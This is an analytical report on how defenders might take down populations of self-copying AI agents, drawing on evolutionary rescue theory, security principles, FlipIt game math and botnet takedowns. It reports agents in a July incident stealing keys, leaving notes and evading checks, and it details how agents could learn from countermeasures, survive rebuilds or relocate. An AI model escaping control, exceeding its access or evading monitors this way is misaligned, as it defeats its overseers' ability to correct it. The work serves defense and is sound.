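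Storage also removes one of the few benefits of slow pressure in biology. In the experiment by Guzella and colleagues, variants suited to high stress disappeared while conditions were still mild. An agent can store such a variant as a file without running it, so a long period of mild pressure would not eliminate it.

A second strike needs different timing when agents can share a fix. In the tumor example, the population stays below 1,000 cells for more than six days because the resistant population has to grow from a single cell. Agents could send a finished redesign to all surviving copies within minutes. If 10,000 copies halve every six hours and a redesign takes a day, 625 are left when the new variant is ready, and the decline may end at once. Defenders would need the second measure in force before then, and it would have to work in a way the agents could not infer from the first.

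A countermeasure that has worked before may fail against a population with different variants. Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, simulated the same abrupt change 100 times for each of 100 starting populations that had evolved under identical conditions. Overall, 44 percent of the runs ended in survival, but one starting population survived in 98 percent of its runs and another in 3 percent. The difference came from the genetic variation each population happened to have when the change occurred. Defenders who can't see what variants an AI population holds should expect similar uncertainty.

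### What a countermeasure teaches

When a drug kills some bacteria, the survivors' mutations are no more likely to be useful. AI agents, however, can compare the copies that a countermeasure removed with those it missed. If all the lost copies used the same cloud provider and the survivors did not, the survivors can reasonably guess that they should avoid that provider. A weak countermeasure leaves many agents running to make such comparisons, and a series of weak countermeasures lets them test each conclusion.

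The nearest parallel in biology is a drug that makes its target mutate faster. *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) models treatments that shrink a population but also create extra mutations that could save it. In the model, an intermediate dose gives the best chance of a cure. This differs from Day and Read's rule that the best dose lies at one of the extremes, because the drug adds more mutations as the dose rises. Defenders would face a similar trade-off if stronger measures revealed more about how those measures worked. The parallel is loose, however, because the drug makes cells more varied but gives them no information about how it works.

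Information theory gives a rough idea of how much agents could learn. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a countermeasure removes half of all copies, each copy's fate can reveal up to one bit about how the countermeasure works. If it removes 1 percent or 99 percent, the limit is about 0.08 bits per copy, because the outcome was nearly certain in advance. Agents can therefore learn the most per copy from a countermeasure of intermediate strength, just as intermediate doses tend to produce the most resistance.

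But a large population can learn a lot from a measure that nearly succeeds. At 0.08 bits each, 10,000 copies provide about 800 bits, and identifying one of 10,000 possible evasions takes only about 13 bits. The real amount would be much lower if the copies were nearly identical, or if the survivors knew little about those that had disappeared. Even so, the agents could learn as much as they need from an abrupt measure that leaves 1 percent of them alive. Such a measure reliably prevents learning only if it leaves no survivors.

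Even completely removing one population may not stop others from learning from the takedown. Agents elsewhere could read public reports of it or find notes and keys that earlier agents left behind, as happened at OpenAI.

Agents may learn little from very weak measures because they are hard to notice. A population of 10,000 that normally loses 200 copies a day would need about five days to distinguish an extra 20 losses a day from chance. But such a measure also removes few copies. Monitoring is a better option for defenders because it can reveal how the agents work without removing any of them. Defenders can expand it step by step without creating the pressure that the warning is about, provided the agents don't detect it.

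Defenders can also make a measure harder to learn from without weakening it. If they shut down copies as soon as a check catches them, the agents can work out which action triggered the shutdown. Recording the detections and removing all the affected copies together a few days later makes the cause harder to identify. The delay gives the agents more time to do harm, so it suits cases where they are doing little damage and have not started to redesign.

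No published experiment appears to measure how much AI agents learn from a weak countermeasure compared with a strong one. Researchers could test this fairly simply by deploying a defense against the same agents in an isolated network, either all at once or in several steps, and recording how many copies the agents lose before they find a way through. They would also need to vary how much the agents can see of one another's failures, since that may matter more than the strength of each step.

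### When a partial measure is worth using

The warning against gradual pressure is strongest when defenders already have a measure that could remove every copy before the agents finish a redesign. Using weaker versions first would let some agents survive and give them time and information, with little benefit to defenders. The warning is also strong when each step is a stricter form of the one before, such as a limit on network traffic that tightens every week, because agents that adapt to this week's limit will already have made many of the changes they need for next week's.

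The warning is much weaker when no available measure can eliminate the population. Whatever defenders do, some copies will survive and learn, so it makes sense to compare the harm a partial measure prevents with what the survivors learn from it. Defenders who rejected a partial measure because of what happened to bacteria in wells of antibiotic would be trying to preserve the effectiveness of a decisive strike they did not have. Whether to act now or wait for a stronger measure is a separate decision.

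A measure can be partial in strength or in reach. A cloud provider that removes every copy from its own machines puts abrupt pressure on those copies, even though copies elsewhere are untouched. The danger comes when other providers introduce the same measure later. Agents could then adapt on one network before meeting the defense on the next, like yeast that moved from moderately salty wells to saltier ones. Providers can avoid this by acting on the same day, but they can't entirely remove the problem, because some networks will always have weaker defenses and agents can practice there.

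Other partial measures, such as cutting agents off from a rented model or from a channel they use to share results, lengthen the redesign time. This gives a full-strength measure that follows soon afterward a better chance of working, so rejecting these partial measures as gradual pressure would be a mistake.

A partial measure also does little harm if it reveals nothing about the rest of the defense. Adapting to one stress did not prepare algae for a different one, and likewise an agent that has found new credentials is no better hidden from a scan of its network traffic. Agents might still become somewhat better at evading defenders in general, as the starved yeast seems to have become somewhat better able to evolve. But in the example with four checks, defenders who use one check early still leave the agents with 1,000 combinations to search when the other three arrive together, while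 defenders who use three early leave only ten.

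## How security practice models an adversary that adapts

Defenders who hold measures in reserve, or hide what triggered a takedown, are relying on secrets. Security engineers try to rely on as few secrets as possible. They have long planned for adaptive enemies differently, by assuming that the enemy already knows how a defense works.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

The assumption comes from military ciphers. *La cryptographie militaire* (Auguste Kerckhoffs, 1883) lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that correspondents can change the key, the short secret that sets up the cipher, whenever they like. Petitcolas concludes from these two requirements in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) that any secret is a possible point of failure,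 so a security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe think, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, that people often forget that secrets should be easy to replace.

Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carried the same codebook, the enemy could capture a copy in any battle. Detection rules shared by hundreds of cloud providers would be just as exposed, especially to agents that can steal stored secrets as quickly as the agents at OpenAI did in July.

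Kerckhoffs also rejected an early argument about rates. Some experts held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change keys at will. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages must stay secret for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to help. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. Changing keys often would solve this, but he thought it unwise to count on an army doing so throughout a long campaign.

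The same objection applies when defenders reuse a countermeasure. If they apply it to 50 networks in turn and agents need four hours to get around it on the first, the agents will need almost no time on the other 49.

Shannon's mathematical theory of secrecy, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumes that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He conceded that real codebreakers often know less, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually learn the system, though he did not estimate how long that would take.

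Shannon calculated how much intercepted text an enemy with unlimited time would need to solve a cipher. If the cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, about 30 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one solution. To keep messages perfectly secret, the sender must produce new key at least as fast as new text. These limits depend on how much the enemy observes, not on how fast the enemy works.

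Defenders can apply the principle to AI agents by treating their choice of measures as the secret key. In the earlier example, they picked five of 20 unrelated measures at random. They could publish the whole list, because the agents still wouldn't know which of the 15,504 possible combinations they had picked. Any agents that survive a takedown may know the combination used, so defenders need to draw a new one for the next takedown.

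### Testing against an attacker who has studied the defense

Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs designed to make an AI system err, learned to test their defenses in a similar way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defender to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Defenders should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except a few secrets, which must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A random number that the defense draws afresh each time can qualify, but a fixed number that it adds to every output cannot, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

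Carlini and colleagues also explain why random testing is not enough. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who understands the system might find it at once. Organisms vary blindly, as random tests do, whereas an agent that designs its variants is more like the attacker. A million blindly varied copies would almost certainly miss such a weakness, so a defense that has held against blind variation may still fail against such an agent.

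Testing defenses against attackers who adapt to them became common, but defenses tested this way still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no new defenses were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They defeated all 13 defenses they examined, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

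Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since each must be carefully tailored to its target. That conclusion is now out of date, as *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break such defenses on their own and describes the task as hard but within reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past AI safeguards about half the time.

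This suggests that defenders facing an AI population could test a countermeasure they want to hold in reserve by describing it fully to capable agents in an isolated network and seeing whether any get through. The testers should not be the people who built the measure, because builders tend to try the attacks they had in mind from the start. Defenders would also have to keep records of the test out of later training data, or future models might learn to evade the measure, much as OpenAI's training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

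### Planning for defenses that have already failed

Engineers also plan for the possibility that their tests missed something. In the "assume breach" approach, they presume that an intruder is already inside the system. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) quotes a senior official of the U.S. National Security Agency as saying that the agency assumes parts of its own systems are already compromised. The paper recommends designing systems to withstand repeated total compromise, including the theft of cryptographic keys.

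In practice, this means limiting what each credential gives access to and keeping logs where an intruder can't erase them. It also means replacing keys and rebuilding machines on a schedule, whether or not anyone has seen a problem. If OpenAI had rebuilt its package store every week, it would have done so five times in the 40 days between noticing the agents' activity and taking its first countermeasure. The agents might have returned through the same flaws, but each rebuild would have wiped their message board and any keys they had left there.

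Scheduled rebuilding also raises coverage because it removes copies that defenders never detected. It works only on machines the defenders control, so it cannot remove copies on other people's TV boxes.

### The kill chain

Spies who break into computer networks try repeatedly, adjusting their methods each time. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, treats that persistence as a weakness. It divides an intrusion into seven phases, called the kill chain, and defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The attacker researches a target, packages an attack, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs a backdoor, connects it to a control server, and steals or damages something.

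Attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks because building everything anew each time is impractical. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want defenders to analyze even blocked attacks and work out what the later phases would have looked like. They describe three attempts on Lockheed Martin by the same attackers, on March 3, 4 and 23, 2009, each using an email with a malicious attachment.

| Part of the attack | When the attackers changed it |
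|---|---|
| Network address from which they sent the email | Within a day, then kept |
| Sender's name and email address | Between March 4 and 23 |
| Software flaw they exploited | Between March 4 and 23 |
| Key that scrambled the attachment's contents | Between March 4 and 23 |
| Method of scrambling | Never |
| Backdoor and its installer | Never |
| Control server | Never |

The third email exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed Martin had known about. Microsoft released a patch 50 days later, but Lockheed Martin recognized other parts of the attack and stopped it at once.

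The table also gives a rough idea of redesign times. A filter that recognized only the sending address would have failed within a day, one that recognized only the exploit within three weeks, and one that recognized the backdoor would have lasted longer than the 20 days on record. If defenders recognize every part, the attackers have to change them all, which takes at least as long as changing the slowest one, even if they work on all the parts at once.

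However, these intervals record only when the attackers changed something, and they may have been able to do it much sooner. Lockheed Martin stopped the emails on delivery, so the attackers may not have known that anyone recognized their backdoor. If they had known, they might have replaced it in an afternoon.

AI agents could be more thorough than these attackers. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that people reuse parts out of convenience, personal preference or ignorance. If defenders recognize seven parts and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of replacing each one, the chance of replacing all seven is 21 percent. An agent with a 99 percent chance of replacing each part would replace all seven 93 percent of the time.

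The command-and-control phase may also disappear. The attackers of 2009 needed a control server because a person had to direct the backdoor, but an agent that carries its own model can direct itself. If the agent rents a model hosted elsewhere, it still has to contact that model, so defenders could look for that connection much as they once looked for control servers.

Hutchins and colleagues also write that defenders keep an advantage if they introduce countermeasures faster than their adversaries evolve. They give no figure for either rate and leave the attacker's costs and benefits to later research.

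### The Pyramid of Pain

*The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks the indicators defenders use to recognize an attacker by how hard they are for the attacker to change, with the easiest at the bottom. The last column of the table is an estimate for AI agents, based mainly on the July incident.

| What defenders recognize | What the attacker has to do | Likely redesign time for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
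| The fingerprint (hash) of an exact file | Change one bit of the file | Seconds |
| A numeric network address | Switch to another address | Seconds or minutes |
| A domain name | Register, pay for and host a new one, which may take a day or two to become visible | Little shorter than for people |
| Traces that a tool leaves on a network or machine | Find out what gave the tool away and adjust it | Minutes to hours, if the agents can tell what gave it away |
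| A tool | Find or write another and learn to use it | Hours |
| A way of operating | Learn new behavior | Hours to days |

Bianco gave a time only for replacing domain names. The rest of his ranking reflects how much work people must do to replace each item, and the attacks on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do some of that work within hours. Agents might therefore replace a tool faster than a domain name, even though tools rank three levels higher if network and machine traces are counted separately.

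Delays that come from outside the agents are harder for them to shorten. A registrar may take a day to activate a domain name, and a bank may take a week to open an account, however capable the applicant is. Defenders who expect to face AI agents could therefore rank measures by the source of the delay. Measures that make agents wait for other people or institutions should stay useful longer than measures that only make them think.

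The ranking also shows why a fast response can be less useful than a slow one. If defenders need an hour to block a file by its fingerprint and agents need a minute to alter the file, the block works less than 2 percent of the time. If defenders need two days to recognize a tool by its behavior and agents need ten days to replace it, the countermeasure works 83 percent of the time. But if agents can replace the tool in four hours, the countermeasure works only 8 percent of the time, and defenders also have to respond faster.

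Defenders do not always use the information they have. After the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a group of Chinese hackers, Bianco wrote that he saw a great deal of discussion of the group's domain names but little of the report's information on more than 40 of the group's tools. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that a research center at the nonprofit MITRE built on Bianco's ranking to help defenders write detections that are harder to evade. The method keeps his principle that detections higher up the pyramid take attackers more effort to evade.

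### FlipIt and its critical rate

Van Dijk and colleagues calculated when an attack stops being worth its cost. In their game FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. The attacker might break into the server, for example, and the defender might reinstall it. Players can't see each other's moves and find out who had control only when they make a move. A player's score is the share of time spent in control minus the cost of moving.

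Suppose both players move at regular intervals but start at random moments. The defender moves d times a day and the attacker a times, with the defender at least as fast. The chance that the attacker moves between two of the defender's moves is a/d. On average, the attack comes halfway through that interval, so the attacker holds the resource for half of it. That gives:

attacker's share of the time = a/(2d)

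Let c be the cost of one attack, measured in days of control. Then:

attacker's net gain = a/(2d) − ca = a × (1/(2d) − c)

The bracket is negative when:

d > 1/(2c)

If the defender's moves are less than 2c apart, where c is the cost of an attack measured in days of control, every attack costs more than it brings in, and the attacker does best by giving up. The defender therefore has to move more than five times a day if an attack costs 0.1 days of control, and more than 50 times a day if it costs 0.01 days.

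Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the threshold is the same for faster and slower attackers, so an attacker cannot escape it by moving faster than the defender. When the attacker moves faster, its share is 1 − d/(2a), and its net gain is 1 − d/(2a) − ca. With c = 0.1, a defender who moves six times a day is above the threshold. An attacker who also moves six times a day holds the resource half the time, but its moves subtract 0.6 from its gain, leaving a net loss of 0.1. At 12 moves a day, the attacker holds the resource 75 percent of the time, but its moves subtract 1.2, and the net loss grows to 0.45.

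Below the threshold, the attacker's best rate is √(d/(2c)), which is faster than the defender's. The table uses c = 0.1.

| Defender's moves per day | Attacker's best number of moves per day | Share of time the attacker has control | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 78% | 55% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 61% | 23% |
| 4.9 | 4.95 | 50% | 1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A small increase in the defender's speed can therefore reduce the attacker's control from half the time to none. A defender who stops just short of the threshold spends nearly as much effort as deterrence requires and still loses control half the time.

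Moving that fast may cost the defender too much. If the attacker knows the defender's rate and responds to it, deterrence is the defender's best policy as long as an attack costs at least 54 percent as much as a defensive move. When each side's moves cost 0.1 days, deterrence uses up just over half the resource's value. If an attack costs only 0.05 days and a defensive move still costs 0.1, deterrence takes more than ten moves a day and uses up the entire value. The defender then does slightly better by moving about once every 38 hours, which leaves the attacker in control 87.5 percent of the time.

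Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to reduce the resources their own moves require. They see particular promise in virtual machines, simulated computers that a data center can discard and rebuild from a clean copy. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to rebuilding these machines, resetting passwords, changing cryptographic keys and auditing cloud providers.

A defender can benefit from announcing its pace in advance. Suppose each move subtracts 0.05 days from the defender's score and 0.1 from the attacker's. If neither side commits to a rate, the game settles with the defender making five moves a day and the attacker 2.5. The attacker then holds the resource a quarter of the time but makes no net gain. If the defender credibly promises slightly more than five moves a day, the attacker has a reason not to play at all.

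### What weakens the threshold

The defender should announce only its average pace, because an attacker who knows the exact times gains a large advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues consider an attacker who learns, on each move, when the defender last moved. If the defender moves at regular intervals, this attacker can strike immediately after each defensive move and keep control until the next. Attacking then remains worthwhile until the defender moves 1/c times a day, twice the previous threshold.

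With c = 0.1, a defender who moves eight times a day at regular intervals would deter an uninformed attacker, but an informed one would hold the resource almost all the time. The defender can prevent much of this by moving at random times, so that knowing the last move does not help to predict the next. If the defender still averages eight moves a day, an informed attacker's best response gives it control only about 32 percent of the time. Consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender can make the average rate public and keep only the times secret, like a cryptographic key.

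To use the threshold against AI agents, defenders would have to know how much of the agents' resources each attack uses. In the test by Air and colleagues, each copy took about 54 minutes to set up. If an attack used only 54 minutes of another machine's time, and that time were worth as much to the agent as 54 minutes' control of the new machine, defenders would have to rebuild machines at least every 108 minutes to deter uninformed agents and every 54 minutes to deter informed ones. If better tools cut the time used to one minute, the intervals would fall to two minutes and one minute. These figures are only an illustration, because control in FlipIt changes hands instantly and a real break-in takes time.

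A redesign can also defeat the threshold by letting the agent survive rebuilds. In the basic game every defensive move succeeds, but van Dijk and colleagues mention a variant in which some fail. Suppose a redesigned agent has a 50% chance of surviving each rebuild. It then holds a machine for an average of one and a half intervals between rebuilds instead of half an interval, so defenders have to rebuild three times as often to deter it. With c = 0.1, that means 15 times a day instead of five. If the agent can survive every rebuild, for instance by infecting the clean copy from which defenders restore the machine, they can't deter it by rebuilding more often.

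The basic game also has only one resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several, since an attacker in practice can usually choose among many targets. Defenders who make one network unprofitable may only drive the agents to another, protecting the first network without reducing the population.

### Moving-target defense

A moving-target defense keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Defenders might change network addresses, software versions or the layout of a program's memory. They try to make each change before the attacker has finished studying the previous arrangement, so this defense also depends on acting within the redesign time.

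*A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts the game FlipIt to moving-target defense. The attacker must search for a random length of time before taking control, while the defender tries to learn how long searches usually take and decides when and where to move. The paper illustrates the problem but includes no measurements from real systems. No published experiment appears to show how well moving-target defense works against a population of AI agents.

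A calculation shows why the randomness matters. Suppose agents start searching for a way to control a system after each change and, once they succeed, keep control until the next change. If the search always takes ten hours and defenders change the system every eight, the agents never gain control. If the search instead averages ten hours and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, they control the system 31 percent of the time. Changing the system every two hours would reduce this to 9 percent. But if the agents then cut their average search to one hour, they would have control 57 percent of the time.

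The changes must also be new to the agents. If defenders rotate among 12 arrangements, agents can store a working attack for each and stop searching once they have all 12. Rebuilding a machine from the same clean copy similarly restores the flaw that let the agents in, so a break-in that first took days of research might be repeated in minutes. Defenders therefore need to find and fix the flaw between rebuilds, or at least vary the setup enough that the old attack fails.

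### Speed thresholds and cost thresholds

In both rescue theory and FlipIt, defenders win above a certain rate, but for different reasons. The population in rescue theory cannot adapt in time, while the attacker in FlipIt already knows how to take the resource but gives up because doing so isn't worth the effort. The ln(N)/T condition depends on the redesign time and, weakly, on the number of copies, whereas the FlipIt threshold depends on neither.

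The two can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents. If a redesign takes a week but attacks cost almost nothing, defenders could wipe out the population within the week if they reached every copy, but no realistic pace of defense would deter the agents. If a redesign takes a minute but every attack requires an expensive new account, defenders cannot keep up with the redesigns but may be able to make attacks unprofitable.

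Victories also differ in how long they last. A population that has lost its last copy cannot return unless someone releases it again, whereas a deterred attacker can come back as soon as the defender slows the rebuilding. At five rebuilds a day, keeping an attacker deterred takes 1,825 rebuilds a year for each machine, so deterrence makes sense mainly where rebuilding is automatic and cheap.

Cost deters attackers only if they care about it. In July, OpenAI was paying for the agents' computing, so poor returns would not necessarily have discouraged them. FlipIt describes criminals or spies with a budget better than it describes agents that pursue a goal with someone else's money.

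Costs may constrain agents that fund themselves, even if the agents don't calculate them. Suppose control of a machine is worth a dollar an hour and each break-in costs two dollars. If defenders rebuild the machine every three hours, at times the agents can't predict, an agent that attacks infrequently keeps control for an average of an hour and a half and loses 50 cents per break-in. Agents that keep attacking will run out of money and stop making copies. If defenders rebuild every five hours, the same agents make 50 cents per break-in and can pay for growth. The cost threshold determines whether such a population shrinks, much as the critical rate does in biology.

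### Objections to worst-case models

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited knowledge and abilities will defeat any defense, for instance by altering the AI model itself. They therefore insist that defenders state reasonable limits on the attacker before testing. Few defenses pass even with these limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews more than a decade of work and finds no defense that satisfactorily combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to work with large models.

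The same reasoning could lead defenders to give up on fighting an AI population. If they assume that the agents have already prepared a variant for every countermeasure, the redesign time is zero and no takedown seems worthwhile. Real agents can know much less than this assumes. For example, agents at OpenAI tried to get around a check that didn't exist.

A broken defense can still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that defenses performed worse than their designers had claimed, but they note that some of the techniques may still have value. Kerckhoffs required a cipher to be practically unbreakable, even if not mathematically so. Likewise, a countermeasure that takes agents a week to evade may be very useful to defenders who need only two days.

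Carlini and colleagues justify artificial limits on the attacker by arguing that a defense that fails against a weak attacker will almost certainly fail against a stronger one. Success against a weak attacker is much less informative, so a countermeasure that holds against agents with a small budget would need to be tested again against agents with a larger one.

Worst-case models also rarely specify how fast defenders should act. Shannon expected the enemy to learn the system "eventually". Hutchins and colleagues want defenders to be faster than their adversaries, and Bianco wants defenders to respond "quickly enough". FlipIt gives a rate, but only if the cost of an attack can be expressed as a period of control, and nobody has measured that cost for self-copying agents.

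Adaptive testing could provide the missing estimate of redesign time if testers recorded times as well as outcomes. They would give agents full knowledge of a countermeasure and measure how long the agents took to produce and test the first variant that survived. Real agents would usually have to discover the countermeasure first, so the estimate would tend to err on the short side, provided the test agents were as capable and had as much computing power as the real ones. If the fastest of many trials took six hours, defenders facing 10,000 copies would have to halve the population at least every 27 minutes.

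## What takedowns of criminal networks show

Nobody has yet tried to take down a population of self-copying AI agents, but police and technology companies have often taken down criminal networks. Because the criminals deliberately redesign their tools, these operations are the closest record of strong countermeasures against an adaptive opponent. Most takedowns are abrupt, because investigators prepare in secret and then seize everything they can reach at once.

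### Two botnets that came back

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet, one of the largest, infected more than 1.5 million machines. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays.

Authorities from eight countries took over the Emotet botnet in January 2021. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators gained control of it from the inside and redirected the infected computers to police servers. Police also removed the malware from infected computers in a mass uninstall (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*).

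Emotet stayed dormant for almost ten months, until computers infected with another program, TrickBot, began installing it again on November 15, 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, soon found it at least half as active as in January. The new version encrypted its messages differently, disguised its code better and also spread through fake Windows app installers.

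The ten months before Emotet returned may partly reflect how long it took for a major customer to want the botnet again, rather than time spent redesigning it. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports that the operators of the Conti ransomware had a large part in bringing Emotet back.

TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when Microsoft and its partners tried to disrupt it before the U.S. election. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) says they identified 69 core servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By October 18, they had taken down 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent. They sometimes identified a new server, found its host, settled the legal route and shut the server down in less than three hours.

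That was faster than OpenAI's response in July 2026, but TrickBot survived. Although the operation disabled 94 percent of the servers, SecurityWeek reported that it had cut off only a fairly small percentage of the infected computers. Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months, and TrickBot was the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021. Emotet's operators also used TrickBot's machines to start again after a later operation against them, undoing part of that operation.

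### Criminals who rent out their tools

LockBit rents ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and hand over a fifth of each ransom. It accounted for between a quarter and a third of ransomware attacks in 2023. On February 19, 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took control of LockBit's systems. Global Initiative, a research network on organized crime, reports that the agencies took down 34 servers and 14,000 accounts, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested three affiliates. Affiliates who logged in found a personal message from the police.

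LockBit had a new website within five days of the takedown and listed 95 victims on it over the following weeks. But Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* found that more than two-thirds of them had been attacked before the takedown. In May 2024, the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent and that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was judging its own operation. Trend Micro, which had contributed research to it, also saw a clear drop in infections.

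A real recovery took much longer than five days. LockBit launched a new version in September 2025, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) ranks it fourth among ransomware groups in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 victims. That was about 8 percent of the victims all groups listed, compared with 20 to 30 percent before the takedown. The count relies on LockBit's own claims, which may again include old or invented victims.

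The new version encrypts files faster and gives them random extensions, so security software has more trouble recognizing it. About a fifth of LockBit's victims are now in the United States, down from more than half. The group possibly wants to avoid American investigators, though Check Point Research notes that new affiliates from other regions could also explain the shift.

LockBit's decline did not shrink ransomware as a whole. All groups together listed 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as in the first quarter of 2024. Affiliates can change groups. LockBit gained 20 affiliates in December 2023, about twice its usual monthly number, after police disrupted its rival ALPHV.

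Lumma, a rented program that steals passwords, recovered much faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes a May 2025 operation that seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, while the U.S. Justice Department seized the central command structure. Lumma's developer said the authorities had also wiped the main server twice, including its backups, but could not confiscate the server because it was outside their jurisdiction.

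Lumma's operators rebuilt their network within days, and Recorded Future (2025) found no sign of affiliates leaving. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* found that attacks on the company's customers dipped slightly in May and returned to usual levels in June and July. By then the operators had moved many of their domains from Cloudflare, an American company, to other providers, including some in Russia that may be less responsive to police.

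Paganini (2025) reports in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* that the banking malware DanaBot returned in November 2025, six months after a police operation disrupted it in May. Its operators had rebuilt their control network with addresses on Tor, a system that hides where servers are, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

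### Two waves against DDoS-for-hire services

A DDoS attack floods a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. Some websites sell such attacks for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized these sites in two waves. On December 14, 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those operating. On May 5, 2023, they seized 13 domains belonging to 11 services, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

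The researchers worked with the police. They had checked every active service weekly before the takedown, so they knew which ones disappeared for good. They hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They also used commercial estimates of web traffic, 1,704 forum posts and about 34,000 chat messages.

The study combined four datasets to measure attacks. Two came from honeypots, decoy machines that record attempts to misuse them. The third came from NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks, and the fourth from the totals that services advertise on their own sites. A regression compared the number of attacks after each wave with the number expected from earlier trends and the season. The percentages in this table are converted from the regression coefficients.

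| Dataset | Weekly attacks before and after the December wave | Estimated drop after the December wave | 95 percent range for the May wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 27% drop to 121% rise |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 58% drop to 9% rise |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type these services mostly sell | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 10% drop to 17% rise |
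| Services' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 9% drop to 9% rise |

Vu and colleagues put the December drop at 20 to 40 percent and find that it lasted six weeks at most. The May wave had no statistically significant effect in any dataset. The honeypot data are too noisy to rule out a sizable drop in May, but the other two datasets make a drop of more than about 10 percent unlikely.

Christmas may explain part of the December drop, because attacks often fall around then. Around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, attacks fell by an estimated 37 percent in the Hopscotch data and 18 percent in the NETSCOUT data. These drops are about as large as those after the December wave a year later. The other two datasets show no significant drop in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect of its own. Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop as an upper bound on that effect.

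Of the 48 services that police seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services seized in May returned, in a median of 42 hours. A service that returned after 19 hours and lost its domain again in May had been offline for less than 1 percent of the time between the two waves. The police were slow partly because they had to gather evidence and follow legal procedures in several countries.

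Services that returned quickly after the December wave drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits at their new domains than at their old ones, even though most of the new names were nearly the same. The number of attacks still recovered, so the seized services can't have been responsible for most of the recovery. Two major services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that services reported, survived both waves at roughly the same size, and many small new services made up the difference. The market therefore recovered mainly because police had not reached all of it and newcomers kept arriving, and less because the seized services redesigned themselves.

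### Why the May wave did less

Operators may have learned from the December takedown. In May, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was two hours, down from eight in December. The share of seized domains with American registrars fell from 88 to 69 percent, which suggests that some operators had switched to registrars where domains were harder to seize. But operators took longer overall to return in May than in December, and Vu and colleagues had too few cases to test whether any of these differences were due to chance.

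The return rate could have risen without any operator learning anything. If each of the 11 services had the same 52 percent chance of returning as in December, the chance of all 11 returning would be less than 1 in 1,000. But nine had already shown that they were able and willing to rebuild. If those nine were certain to return and the other two each had a 52 percent chance, the chance of all 11 returning would be 27 percent. Vu and colleagues likewise suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. In evolutionary terms, the December wave would then have selected among existing variants, with no need for new ones.

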